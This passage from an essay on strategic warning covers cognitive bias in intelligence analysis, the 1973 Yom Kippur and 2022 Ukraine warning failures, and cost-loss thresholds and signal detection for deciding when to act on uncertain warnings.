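The first term covers signals that point the wrong way, and the second covers correct signals that he misreads. If the sum is more than one half, which happens when q is greater than 1 − 1/(2θ), more evidence will on average make him surer of his mistake. The threshold is one contrary signal misread in six when signals are right 60% of the time, and one in three when they are right 75% of the time. If signals are right 60% of the time and he misreads one contrary signal in four, he has a 17.5% chance of ending up permanently convinced of the wrong hypothesis, however long he goes on reading. Without the bias, the chance would be zero. In this model the bias is more dangerous when signals are weak, as they usually are in a partial warning.

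Deception planners have long exploited the tendency of a first reading to shape later ones. Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, recounts a British attempt during the Second World War to discredit a German agent they had turned, in the hope of making their other double agents more credible. However blatantly the agent behaved, the Germans still believed he was loyal. Heuer advises deceivers to reinforce what the target already believes, which is far easier than changing his mind.

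### What "serious possibility" means

An analyst who has avoided all this still has to put his conclusion into words, which the reader then interprets. In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellites that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, a historian who helped run the office, what odds this meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the members of the board that had agreed the wording, and their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

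Kent told the story in a 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*, which proposed fixed meanings for a few phrases. "Probable", for instance, would mean 75%, give or take about 12 points. Readers do not share such meanings unless someone teaches them. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999) describes a test in which 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports put percentages on sentences that differed only in the probability phrase. The officers' answers differed widely. He also describes an analyst who wrote that a ceasefire "could be broken within a week" and meant a chance of about 30%. A colleague who had helped prepare the article thought the chance was about 80%.

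Readers interpret a vague phrase to fit what they already expect, which is worse than if their interpretations varied at random. In 1986 Thomas Wallsten and his colleagues found that people took the same probability word to mean a higher number when they thought the event was common. For example, "likely" meant a higher probability for snow in December than for snow in October. An officer who thinks war improbable will therefore tend to read "a serious possibility of war" as a low number and feel that the warning supports his view. In effect he counts his prior probability twice, once when he interprets the phrase and again when he combines it with everything else he knows.

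Official glossaries help only partly. The American intelligence standard of 2015 defines "likely" as 55–80%, and the British scale defines "realistic possibility" as 40% to just under 50%. In a study published in 2014, David Budescu and his colleagues tested a similar glossary, from the UN's climate panel, on people in 24 countries. Readers who had the glossary still gave figures too close to 50%, but readers came nearer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared beside the phrase in the sentence. A writer who means 65% can easily add such a range. A range also shows how unsure the writer is, which matters in work such as reading satellite images. CIA's *In the Face of Ambiguity* (2023) reports on interviews and other research with 26 analysts, who constantly met ambiguity in such images while their customers expected precise answers.

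### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Heuer's best-known remedy for the influence of a first guess is a procedure called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, he illustrates it with the question of whether Iraq would retaliate after American missiles hit its intelligence service's headquarters in 1993.

The analyst first lists the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who disagree. In this case Iraq might do nothing, sponsor some minor terrorism or plan a major attack. Next he lists the evidence, including his assumptions and any expected evidence that is missing. He then draws a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and works along each row, marking whether the item is consistent with each hypothesis. Saddam Hussein's public statement that he would not retaliate is consistent with all three. He might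 say this whatever he planned, so it does not help the analyst choose between them. An increase in radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents counts against Iraq doing nothing.

In the fourth step the analyst revises the hypotheses and drops evidence that does not distinguish between them. He works down the columns to compare the hypotheses only after this step. He tries to reject them, and favours the one with the least evidence against it rather than the one with the most evidence for it. He then checks how far the conclusion depends on a few items that might be wrong or planted, and reports the likelihood of every hypothesis, not just the leading one. Finally, he names future events that would show he was wrong.

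Much of this is sensible, and working row by row directly addresses the habit of collecting support for the favourite. But in its simplest form, the table omits information that Bayes' rule would use. Suppose three independent reports each have a 90% chance of appearing before an attack and a 30% chance before an exercise. All three are consistent with both, so an analyst who marks only "consistent" or "inconsistent" would disregard them. Together they have a likelihood ratio of 27, enough to raise a 10% probability of attack to 75%. The table also has no column for how likely each hypothesis was at the start. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, point out that for this reason ACH can depart from Bayes' rule when some hypotheses start out much more likely than others. Because the analyst considers one item at a time, he can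 also easily miss that two reports came from the same source.

Dhami and her colleagues randomly assigned fifty intelligence analysts to use ACH or not on a problem with a known correct answer, and coded the written record of each analyst's reasoning. The analysts trained in ACH did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, was mixed, and it may have made judgments less consistent and less accurate. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, had already reported the probabilities from the same experiment, so the two papers count as one trial. The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained group was slightly more accurate.

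Later trials also found little benefit from ACH. Karvetski and Mandel (2023), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 participants reports from sources of varying reliability, which are closer to real intelligence than the exact figures in the earlier task. ACH did not make people's probabilities more consistent with one another. The paper also cites a 2019 experiment by Martha Whitesmith in which ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order of evidence. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, tested the layout of the table separately. Heuer's layout did not reduce confirmation bias, but the reverse layout, with hypotheses in the rows and evidence in the columns, did.

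There is little evidence that the method corrects a bad first reading, though none of these trials tested the whole method as a team might use it over several weeks. Its record of assumptions may still help a later reader, even if it does not improve the first analyst's judgment. A simpler approach did much better in the 2018 experiment. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61%. Averaging cancels only errors that analysts do not share, so they would have to form their views before hearing one another's.

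### Experienced analysts and deadlines

Most participants in the experiments on first impressions were students, and little depended on their answers. Heuer conceded in 1981 that it is hard to show that a particular historical misjudgment was mainly caused by this kind of mental bias. His own evidence came from his training courses, where experienced analysts agreed that the laboratory findings described their work. He also repeated several of the experiments with them in class, but he called these repetitions small and informal demonstrations and did not report their results.

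Better evidence comes from finance, where professionals publish forecasts that anyone can check. In *First Impression Bias*, Hirshleifer, Lourie and colleagues (2021) found that equity analysts' later earnings forecasts were too optimistic if the company had done particularly well in the year before they began following it, and too pessimistic if it had done particularly badly. Bad first impressions had larger and more lasting effects. These analysts are experienced and have money and reputation at stake, and they learn every quarter whether they were right, which analysts of rare threats do not. Russo and his colleagues also found that professional auditors distorted evidence towards the leading option.

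However, most of the intelligence analysts in the second study by Dhami and colleagues in 2024 showed no confirmation bias on their assigned task, and some researchers think the literature overstates how common it is in the profession. This can be consistent with evidence that first readings bias later ones, because a self-contained exercise, with the hypotheses already listed and all the evidence on one page, removes the conditions under which a first guess does most harm. An analyst with a settled theory of the enemy, such as the "Concept" that Israeli intelligence held in 1973, has defended it in writing for years and sees the contrary evidence one piece at a time.

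Deadlines probably increase the influence of a first reading, though the trials of ACH did not test this. According to *Perception*, the demand for an explanation is greatest within two or three days of an event, when analysts have little except their preconceptions to rely on. Once they have put an explanation in writing, they and their organisation have an interest in keeping it. Heuer advises suspending judgment for as long as possible and periodically re-examining important questions from the ground up. An official with two hours of lead time has little time to suspend judgment, but he can still give the whole file to a colleague who has seen none of it and ask for a probability before telling the colleague what everyone else thinks.

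## The same warnings read in opposite ways: 1973 and 2022

A colleague who reads the file afresh may still reach the opposite conclusion, even if both readers are competent and have the facts right. This happened before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973 and before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. In each case, officials agreed on most of what the attackers' armies were doing but disagreed about why.

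### The Concept

Israel had taken the Sinai peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria in 1967. A small regular army held both fronts, and reservists needed time to reach them. According to *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024), Israel expected 48 hours of warning. Major-General Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, had assured the army that he could always give enough notice for an orderly call-up. The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into the outbreak of the war, found no grounds for such an absolute promise.

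Zeira relied on what Israelis called the Concept. As the commission described it, Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse its air force, and Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. The Wilson Quarterly (2014) adds the condition that Egypt have Scud missiles to deter Israeli raids deep into its territory. The theory was convenient because analysts could test it by counting aircraft and missiles. By its logic, any build-up on the Suez Canal while Egypt lacked these weapons had to be for something other than war.

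Political assumptions supported the same conclusion. *The Roots of the “Preconception” before the Yom Kippur War*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS, examines a July 1973 speech by the defence minister, Moshe Dayan. Dayan thought the Soviet Union and the United States both wanted to avoid a war, and the dominant view in Israel was that Moscow could hold Egypt back. But a speaker at a General Staff meeting that April had said that if the Egyptians decided to fight, they would do so even against Russian advice.

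According to Brookings' *The fog of certainty*, the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, thought it would be enough to seize some territory and hold it for a few days, because the superpowers would then step in and force both sides to negotiate. His army planned to cross the canal under cover of anti-aircraft missiles and stop after about ten kilometres. It did not need long-range bombers for that, so the Concept was wrong to treat them as a requirement for war.

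### Two alarms and a yearly exercise

Events had twice seemed to confirm the Concept. In November 1972 sources of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, reported that Sadat had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December. Israel State Archives' *December 1972* recounts the meetings that followed. Zeira put the chance of a canal crossing "close to zero" and called an Egyptian attack illogical. The chief of staff, David Elazar, accepted the estimate but wanted to prepare anyway, since Sadat had done illogical things before. Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, expected fighting on a small scale. Several ministers and the prime minister, Golda Meir, doubted that logic could predict what Sadat would do. Meir said, "It isn't logical, it shouldn't happen, but it might." Sadat did not attack, and Zeira turned out to be right.

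Warnings came again in the spring. On 24 April 1973 Zeira told the government that Egypt was very unlikely to open fire in May. Dayan and Elazar still had the army prepare for war, in an alert known as Blue-White, and no attack came. In the usual account, this expensive false alarm raised Zeira's standing and made his colleagues slower to overrule him in October.

*The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception*, an article based on contemporary minutes, disputes this account. Libyan Mirage and Iraqi Hunter aircraft had reached Egypt in April, which met the Concept's condition, so Israel could no longer dismiss the possibility of war. It prepared for the medium and long term, and it called up reservists for the Independence Day parade, not because of the alarm. On this reading, anyone who applied the Concept strictly should have worried more from April on, and the Agranat Commission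 also judged that the Concept had "in practice become obsolete". In Washington, Roger Merrick, a fairly junior State Department analyst, wrote in May that without a credible American peace initiative, the chance of war within six months was better than even. The Jerusalem Post's *Golda's meltdown*, which describes his memo, adds that many senior Israelis held similar views. They expected a war at some point, though not that October.

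Egypt meanwhile made its preparations look ordinary. Copple describes yearly exercises, beginning in the late 1960s, in which Egyptian troops gathered near the canal and rehearsed an invasion. Because troops gathered there every autumn without a war, their arrival had a likelihood ratio close to 1, and an analyst could learn only from what differed from earlier years. The Agranat Commission found that the size of the October 1973 deployment and its orientation towards the front had no precedent. But Egypt also supplied evidence that this was another exercise. About a week before the war it said it was calling up reservists for the exercise, and on 4 October it announced that it had released 20,000 of them.

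### The last 48 hours

Zeira explained the Egyptian build-up as an exercise and the Syrian deployment as defensive. The departure of Soviet advisers, diplomats and their families from Syria was harder to explain. The Soviets might have quarrelled with their allies or feared that Israel would strike first, but they might also have known that an attack was coming. At the General Staff meeting on 5 October, Zeira said he did not know why 11 Soviet transport planes had landed in Egypt and Syria, according to minutes reported by Israel National News. He did not change his estimate as a result.

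| Israeli time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 October | Ashraf Marwan, the Mossad's best-placed Egyptian source, asks to meet Zamir |
| 5 October, daytime | Generals note that Egypt and Syria could attack at very short notice; Zeira calls the odds "lower than low"; Elazar puts the regular army on high alert |
| 5 October, 16:45 | Military intelligence receives a message explaining the Soviet departures |
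| 5 October, just before midnight | Marwan meets Zamir in London |
| 6 October, 03:50 | Meir's military secretary wakes her with Zamir's warning |
| 6 October, about 04:30 | Zeira reports that war will begin at 18:00 |
| 6 October, 08:05 | Meir begins a meeting at which she sides with Elazar on a large call-up and declines to strike first |
| 6 October, about 14:00 | Egypt and Syria attack |

The Times of Israel argues that the four-sentence message of 16:45 should have changed Zeira's assessment. The commission later accused him of not fully disclosing what he knew about the Soviet evacuation. The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission* reports that he accepted responsibility for not alerting the proper officials.

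Marwan was a confidant of Sadat and the son-in-law of the previous Egyptian president. Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior* translates Zamir's report of their meeting. Marwan put the chance of an attack the next day at 99%, leaving 1% in case Sadat changed his mind. He gave details that others could check, such as Egyptian airliners that had left London and Munich empty and flown to Libya. When Zamir reminded him of an earlier report that war might grow out of a large exercise, he said that this was exactly what was happening. Asked about the logic of starting a war now, he replied that it made no sense. Zeira also thought an attack would be irrational, but Marwan expected one because he knew that Sadat had ordered it.

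According to the telegram, the attack would come "towards evening", but this had become 18:00 by the time the warning reached the army. Meir told her ministers at midday that the hour was uncertain and might be 16:00. The sirens sounded while she was speaking. The commission found that the four-hour error further disrupted the deployment of the regular forces, particularly on the canal.

Zeira's view was less widely shared in Israel than the official estimate suggested. By 5 October, five of the six senior analysts of Egypt and Syria in his research division thought war was certain or highly likely, but the ministers and generals who relied on the division did not know this. Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* reports that one intelligence officer was reprimanded for warning that Syria would attack. According to Israel National News, Zamir testified that officials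 had kept important information from Meir because they were still debating whether it was war or an exercise and did not want to give her "an incomplete report". King Hussein of Jordan secretly visited Meir on 25 September, but accounts conflict on whether he told her explicitly that war was coming, according to Brookings' *Enigma*.

The Agranat Commission placed most of the blame for the mistaken estimates on Zeira and his head of research, and recommended removing both of them and Elazar from their posts. It criticised a system in which only one body evaluated intelligence for the whole government, and faulted Zeira for not using additional means of collection. Its most useful finding for other cases is that Elazar should have recommended a partial call-up of the reserves at the start of the week, to keep the two sides' forces in proportion, and an extensive one by Friday morning, "even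 assuming that the enemy's intentions were still not clear".

Elazar had partly done this by putting the regular army on alert. INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* explains that the alert was not enough because he and Dayan failed to properly assess the risk that the regular troops would struggle to contain an attack until the reserves arrived. They had misjudged the capability of Israel's own army.

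### Ukraine, 2021–22

Russia's build-up was much easier to see. Commercial satellites photographed the camps around Ukraine, and anyone could buy the pictures. American and British intelligence services warned their governments three months before the invasion, according to Copple. On 3 December 2021 The Washington Post published the outline of an American intelligence document that forecast an offensive early in 2022 with up to 175,000 troops. On 18 February President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade. According to Copple, the final, tactical warning came on 19 February, when the Russians set up field hospitals near the border.

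French and German officials did not dispute that the troops were there. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told Le Monde in March 2022 that the Americans had said the Russians would attack, while his own services thought that conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost and that Russia had other options. Bruno Kahl, who ran Germany's foreign intelligence service, told Reuters in late January that Russia was ready to attack but, he believed, had not yet decided to. He was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road.

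Ukrainians disagreed about whether Russia would invade. Kyrylo Budanov, the head of military intelligence, told Military Times in November 2021 that Russia was preparing to attack by early February. The Centre for Defence Strategies, a Kyiv research group led by a former defence minister, argued in January 2022 that a full-scale invasion was unlikely because Russia had gathered far too few troops to occupy the country. President Volodymyr Zelensky complained publicly that Western warnings were spreading panic. In August 2022 he told The Washington Post that openly preparing for war would have cost the economy about $7 billion a month and made the country easier to conquer. His public calm is therefore poor evidence of what he privately believed.

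As in 1973, an earlier buildup had not led to war, and the attacker made a reassuring gesture. Russia had massed more than 100,000 troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and then withdrawn some of them. In February 2022 it held a large exercise in Belarus, and on 15 February it announced that some units were returning to their bases.

The Americans were right that Putin intended to invade, but they overestimated his army and expected Kyiv to fall within days. In March 2022 Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, the director of the American Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators that he had made a bad assessment in doubting the Ukrainians' will to fight. The French sceptics were right that conquest would be enormously costly, and the sceptical Ukrainian analysts were right that the force was too small, but both wrongly assumed that Putin saw this too.

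### Why the readers disagreed

Suppose two analysts agree that a build-up is ten times as likely if an attack is coming as if it is not. The first initially thought an attack 2% likely, or odds of 1 to 49, so his odds become 10 to 49, a probability of about 17%. The second started at 30%, or odds of 3 to 7, and ends at 30 to 7, or about 81%. Their conclusions differ only because their initial estimates did, so more photographs of the same tanks will not resolve the disagreement.

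In 1973 and 2022, the low initial estimate of the chance of attack rested on the argument that a rational adversary would not attack because he knew it would fail or do him more harm than good. In 1973 the argument was wrong about what counted as failure, because Sadat could lose on the battlefield and still get the negotiations he wanted. In 2022 it was wrong about what the adversary knew, since Putin apparently expected little resistance. Predicting an attack therefore requires knowing how the adversary rates his own chances, because even a correct estimate of them can mislead if he does not share it.

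The same argument also changes how readers weigh new evidence. If Putin was threatening war to extract concessions, the threat had to look real, so he would have put tanks at the border whether or not he planned to invade. Only preparations that a bluffer would have little reason to make could distinguish a bluff from an invasion. Field hospitals are moderately good evidence of this kind, though a careful bluffer might set them up for show. Secret orders are much better evidence, but access to such intelligence was unequal, which complicates the claim that everyone had the same evidence in 2022. American officials shared conclusions while protecting many of their sources, and Europeans who remembered the false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 had a reason to discount conclusions that came without sources. Different prior probabilities explain much of the disagreement, but unequal access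 probably explains some of it.

Agreement between intelligence services can mislead as well. American intelligence also thought war was unlikely in October 1973, but Ray Cline, the State Department's intelligence chief, complained during the war that the Israelis had brainwashed the Americans after brainwashing themselves. To the extent that he was right, the American estimate was a copy of the Israeli one and should not have reassured anyone.

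Marwan's report, by contrast, was about Sadat's decision, and Israel State Archives' *The Yom Kippur War October 1973* credits it with moving Israeli estimates from "low probability" to near certainty. If the leaders had held a 5% estimate, a single report would have needed a likelihood ratio of about 1,900 to raise it to 99%. Few human sources deserve that much trust. Zeira later claimed that Marwan was a double agent, though most intelligence officers reject this, according to The Wilson Quarterly. More likely, many of the leaders had already begun to doubt the official figure. The commission found that even military intelligence began to lose confidence on 5 October, and when her secretary woke her, Meir said she had known this would happen, according to Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*.

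Some officials did abandon a theory in time. Before the 1967 war, Aharon Yariv, then head of Israeli military intelligence, believed that Egypt was too deeply involved in Yemen's civil war to fight Israel. Brookings credits him with keeping an alternative theory in reserve and changing his assessment days before the fighting began. But Israel struck first, so nobody can know whether Egypt would have attacked, which weakens the example.

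### What famous failures can prove

Anyone reading about October 1973 now knows how it ended, which makes the warnings look clearer than they were. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect, called hindsight bias, in a 1975 paper, *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*. His participants read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and gave probabilities for four possible outcomes. Some were also told which outcome had supposedly occurred, and different groups were told different outcomes. Those who were not told an outcome gave a British victory a probability of about 34%, while those told that the British had won gave it about 57%. People who were told an outcome also judged the facts that pointed towards it to be more relevant. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still gave it a higher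 probability than people who did not know it.

Like Fischhoff's informed participants, the Agranat Commission already knew the outcome. Its judgment that Zeira should have seen war coming is more vulnerable to hindsight bias than its judgment about the reserves, which rests on the size of the enemy forces and the time a call-up takes, both of which Elazar knew beforehand. Oren, in *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel’s Surprise in the 1973 War*, traces the idea that the Concept caused the surprise to the commission itself, and points out that planners cannot work without assumptions. If war had not come in October, the same Concept might have been remembered as sound judgment.

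Historians also choose their cases by outcome. Suppose a country sees twenty threatening build-ups on its border, two of which end in war, and its chief analyst dismisses all twenty. He is right eighteen times. A historian who studies only the two wars will find plenty of signs that the analyst wrongly dismissed. The same signs appeared in the other eighteen cases, but commissions of inquiry seldom examine such cases. Zeira was right in December 1972 and about May 1973. Whether his method was bad depends on how often such signs led to war and how much worse a miss was than a false alarm.

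Richard Betts, an American political scientist, argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that some intelligence failures are inevitable. The evidence is usually ambiguous, leaders have to act on it under pressure, and the obvious reforms replace one error with another. If analysts always warn of the worst case, they will miss fewer attacks, but they will raise so many false alarms that leaders stop listening. If an official's job is to argue against every estimate, colleagues soon treat the objections as a ritual and ignore them. Betts concluded that governments need some tolerance for disaster and should plan for warnings to fail. His argument is persuasive about failures in general, but it does not excuse any particular one. Israel could have drawn up a detailed plan for its regular army to hold both fronts alone, but the commission found that it had not, because it relied on the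 warning it had been promised.

Erik Dahl dealt with the selection problem more directly in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) by comparing failures with successes. He compared Pearl Harbor with Midway, where American codebreakers identified the target of the next big Japanese attack in 1942 and Admiral Chester Nimitz had his carriers waiting. He also compared terrorist attacks with plots that the authorities had stopped. Dahl found that successful prevention required specific, tactical warning, such as the target and timing of an attack, and leaders willing to listen. Broad strategic warnings, even when accurate, seldom led to effective action. But the comparison doesn't establish how much specific warning contributed to the successes. Careless plotters may leave more specific traces and also be easier to stop, and some foiled plots might never have gone ahead.

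October 1973 fits Dahl's finding, since one telegram with a date in it did more to prompt action than months of general warnings. Copple draws the opposite lesson, arguing that armies should stop planning around unambiguous warning and act on the adversary's posture and readiness instead. The two positions are compatible because Dahl describes what has usually moved leaders to act, while Copple recommends what they should do. But under Copple's approach, Israel might have had to mobilise every autumn because Egypt looked ready to attack. Israel waited for a date and got one about nine and a half hours before the attack, although its plans assumed two days' warning.

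## How likely a threat must be before acting is worth its cost

Israel's leaders waited for a date because they meant to mobilise fully only once they believed war was coming. The Agranat Commission held that Elazar should have called up some reserves earlier. Its view implies a different rule, under which a leader weighs the size of the danger against the burden of acting and may prepare for an attack he does not expect. Weather forecasters have used a simple formula for such decisions since the 1950s.

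### The action threshold

Suppose a threat would do damage L if it is real, and a response costs C and prevents a fraction e of that damage. Let p be the probability that the threat is real. Someone who does nothing expects to lose pL. Someone who responds pays C for certain and still expects to lose p(1 − e)L. Responding is better when

C + p(1 − e)L < pL

which simplifies to

p > C/(eL)

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability above which the response is worth its cost. In the forecasters' version, the response prevents all the damage, so e is 1 and the threshold is C/L. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, credits this version to Thompson (1952) and Murphy (1977). It adds that preparing for extreme weather is often worthwhile even when such weather is unlikely.

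If a response costs 5 and prevents 80% of a loss of 100, it is worth its cost when the probability of the threat is above 5/80, or 6.25%. A warning with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises a prior probability of 1% to about 17%, because the odds rise from 1 to 99 to 20 to 99. The official should act, although about five in six such responses will be false alarms. Six responses cost 30, and on average one of them meets a real threat and saves 80.

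If the prior probability is 0.1%, the same warning raises it only to about 2%, and he should not act. He would have to respond about fifty times, at a total cost of about 250, to save 80 once. The warning is equally strong in both cases, so whether it justifies a response depends on how common such threats are.

Many people find it odd that a warning with a likelihood ratio of 20 can still be wrong most of the time. In *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025) compare this to a car alarm. A burglar who breaks the window will very probably set it off, but so will a passing lorry or a clap of thunder. These are much more common than burglars, so when an alarm sounds, a burglary is unlikely.

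An official who puts the threat at 17% thinks it is probably not real, but he is right to act anyway, and he doesn't need to convince himself or his colleagues that the warning is true. The two analysts in the last section, who put the chance of an attack at 17% and 81%, could both support this response without settling their disagreement. They would have to settle it only if the threshold lay between their estimates, as it would for a full mobilisation that cost 40 and had a threshold of 50%.

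By the same formula, a response is worth at most p × e × L. The official of 6 December 1941 put the chance of a raid on Hawaii at 4.5%. If manning the guns would have prevented half the damage, it was worth doing if it cost less than 2.25% of what a surprise raid would destroy.

The threshold depends heavily on e, the share of damage that the response can prevent, and e depends on time. If a slow decision cuts e from 80% to 10%, the threshold in the example rises from 6.25% to 50%. If e falls to 5%, the response costs as much as it could ever save, so there is no longer any point in responding.

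For the formula to work, C must include all the effects of acting, and L must include all the effects of the threat. The formula treats a 1% chance of losing 100 as equivalent to a certain loss of 1, but someone who could not recover from losing 100 might reasonably act at a lower probability than the formula requires. It also compares acting now with never acting, so it leaves out the value of waiting for more evidence.

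### Misses, false alarms and the criterion

A watch officer or an automatic monitor makes the same kind of decision many times and needs a standing rule for when to raise the alarm. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed in the 1950s to study how a receiver picks a signal out of noise, describes what such a rule can achieve.

A warning system can score each situation by how threatening the evidence looks. Real threats tend to score higher than harmless situations, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity is how far apart the groups are, and it depends on how good the evidence is and how well people or machines interpret it. (Many writers on medical tests and climate warnings instead use "sensitivity" to mean the share of real threats that raise an alarm.) The criterion is the score at which the alarm goes off, and whoever runs the system can choose it.

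Moving the criterion cannot reduce both false alarms and misses. If the officer raises it, some situations that would have set off the alarm no longer do. The harmless ones are false alarms avoided, and the real threats are new misses. Lowering the criterion catches more threats but adds false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of threats caught against the share of harmless situations that raise an alarm, with one point for each possible criterion. Changing the criterion moves the system along its curve. Only greater sensitivity, from better evidence or better interpretation, moves it to a better curve.

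The best point on the curve depends on the action threshold. Expressed as odds, the threshold is C/(eL − C), or 1 to 15 in the example. Dividing it by the prior odds gives the likelihood ratio that the evidence must reach, which is 6.6 for a prior of 1% and about 67 for a prior of 0.1%. A system for detecting rarer threats therefore needs a stricter criterion, even if the costs are the same.

Suppose an office faces 10,000 situations, of which 100 are real threats. Harmless situations score 0 on average and real threats score 2, and each set of scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. As in the earlier example, each alarm adds 5 to the total cost and each missed threat adds 100. Each caught threat also adds 20, because the response prevents only 80% of the damage.

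| Criterion | False alarms (of 9,900) | Misses (of 100) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,950 | 2 | 27,400 |
| 1 | 1,571 | 16 | 11,500 |
| 2 | 225 | 50 | 7,400 |
| 3 | 13 | 84 | 8,900 |
| Never respond | 0 | 100 | 10,000 |

Total cost is lowest at a criterion just under 2. At that setting the office misses about half of the threats, and about four in five of its alarms are false. An inquiry into any one miss would correctly find that the evidence had looked somewhat threatening and that a lower criterion would have caught it. But at a criterion of 1, the office would spend so much on false alarms that it would do better to switch the system off. Better evidence would help far more. If real threats scored 3 on average instead of 2, a criterion of 2 would produce 16 misses instead of 50, with no additional false alarms.

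### Why a skilful warning may not be useful

Climate scientists have recently had to distinguish how accurate a warning is from how useful it is. They study tipping events, in which part of the climate changes abruptly and may not change back, such as a collapse of the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north. A system close to tipping often recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so researchers look for slower recovery in past measurements.

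Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, review how to measure the skill of these warnings. One measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a perfect system and 0.5 for guessing. Another, informedness, adds the share of real events caught to the share of harmless cases left alone and subtracts 1, so guessing scores 0. They describe the optimal setting as the point on the ROC curve closest to perfect performance, but say users can weight missed events and false alarms by cost.

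The system in the table scores well on these measures, with an area under its curve of about 0.92. Its setting closest to perfection is a criterion of 1, where its informedness is 0.68, but at that setting the office would be better off without the system. Informedness gives a false alarm rate of 16% the same weight as a miss rate of 16%, although harmless situations outnumber real threats by 99 to 1.

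Weather forecasters address this question by measuring a forecast's economic value. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a paper on forecasting heavy rain up to six hours ahead, uses the standard calculation, which adds a cost C for every alarm and a loss L for every miss, then divides the total by the number of cases. *Beyond Mean Solar Wind Conditions* (2026), which applies the method to magnetic disturbances caused by the sun, puts the result on a scale where a perfect forecast has a value of 1 and a forecast no better than knowing the long-run frequency has a value of 0. If the value is negative, the user would do better to ignore the forecast. The office's system has a value of about 0.35 at a criterion of 2 and −0.21 at a criterion of 1.

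The forecast's value also depends on who uses it. Without the system, an office that stood to lose 1,000 from each threat, instead of 100, would do best to respond every time, at a total cost of 70,000. Using the system with a criterion of 1 would reduce this to about 41,000, while a criterion of 2 would reduce it only to about 61,000. A criterion of 1 is therefore much better for this office, although it left the first office worse off than having no system. Du Plessis and colleagues suggest a "dashboard" of warnings with different settings for different users.

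Which of two forecasts is better can depend on the user. *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023) compares several ways of summarising a rain forecast. One was more valuable to users whose ratio of protection cost to potential loss was close to the frequency of the event, while another was better for users whose protection costs nearly as much as the damage. A single skill score hides these differences. According to *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015), the Brier skill score, a common one, matches a forecast's overall value only if users' cost-loss ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1. People who guard against catastrophes mostly have ratios near 0, so the score is a poor guide to what a warning is worth to them.

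A correct forecast can also arrive too late. Du Plessis and colleagues divide the delay after a warning into the time needed to reach a decision and the time before the action takes effect. If the total exceeds the time left before the event, an action meant to prevent it will fail, though measures to limit the damage may still help. Du Plessis and colleagues also point out that an action needs no warning if it costs nothing and helps when the event occurs. In the formula, C is then zero, so the threshold is zero too.

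Early warning methods may be less skilful than they appear. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, warn that researchers can choose measurements and thresholds that pick out past tipping events accurately but fail on future ones. In some of their models of two linked systems, warning was possible before the first system tipped but not before the second did. Du Plessis and colleagues add that a test that includes only systems that tipped cannot show how often the same signal appears without a tipping event. Historians who study only the build-ups that ended in war have the same problem.

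Rietkerk and colleagues give an example in which an apparent warning sign lowers the estimated probability of a tipping point. They use a simplified model of the Atlantic currents and suppose that researchers have found a moderate upward trend in one indicator. A trend of this size is only 0.191 times as probable when the model is approaching a tipping point as when its currents weaken smoothly. If experts had thought a tipping point half as likely as smooth weakening, the odds fall from 0.5 to 0.0955, and the probability from about 33% to 8.7%. These figures are illustrative, and the paper draws no conclusion from them about the real Atlantic. But 8.7% is still above a threshold of 6.25%, so someone with the costs in the earlier example should still act, even though the new evidence is reassuring. Rietkerk and colleagues also note that a fairly low probability of tipping might already justify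 raising the alarm.

A warning system also affects what people do when it gives no warning. *Do early warning signals of tipping points lead to better decisions?* (Diekert, Heyen and colleagues, 2025) models a decision-maker who profits from stressing a natural system without knowing where its tipping point is. The University of Augsburg's summary, *Do early warning signals lead to better decisions*, gives the example of a fishery. Managers who know they have a warning system start more cautiously. If no warning comes, they conclude that the tipping point is probably still some way off and catch more fish, which in some cases makes the total risk of collapse higher than it would be without the system. They may still be better off on average because they earn more from fishing. The trigger with the greatest economic value is different from the one that reduces risk the most, so whoever sets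 it has to weigh economic value against lower risk.

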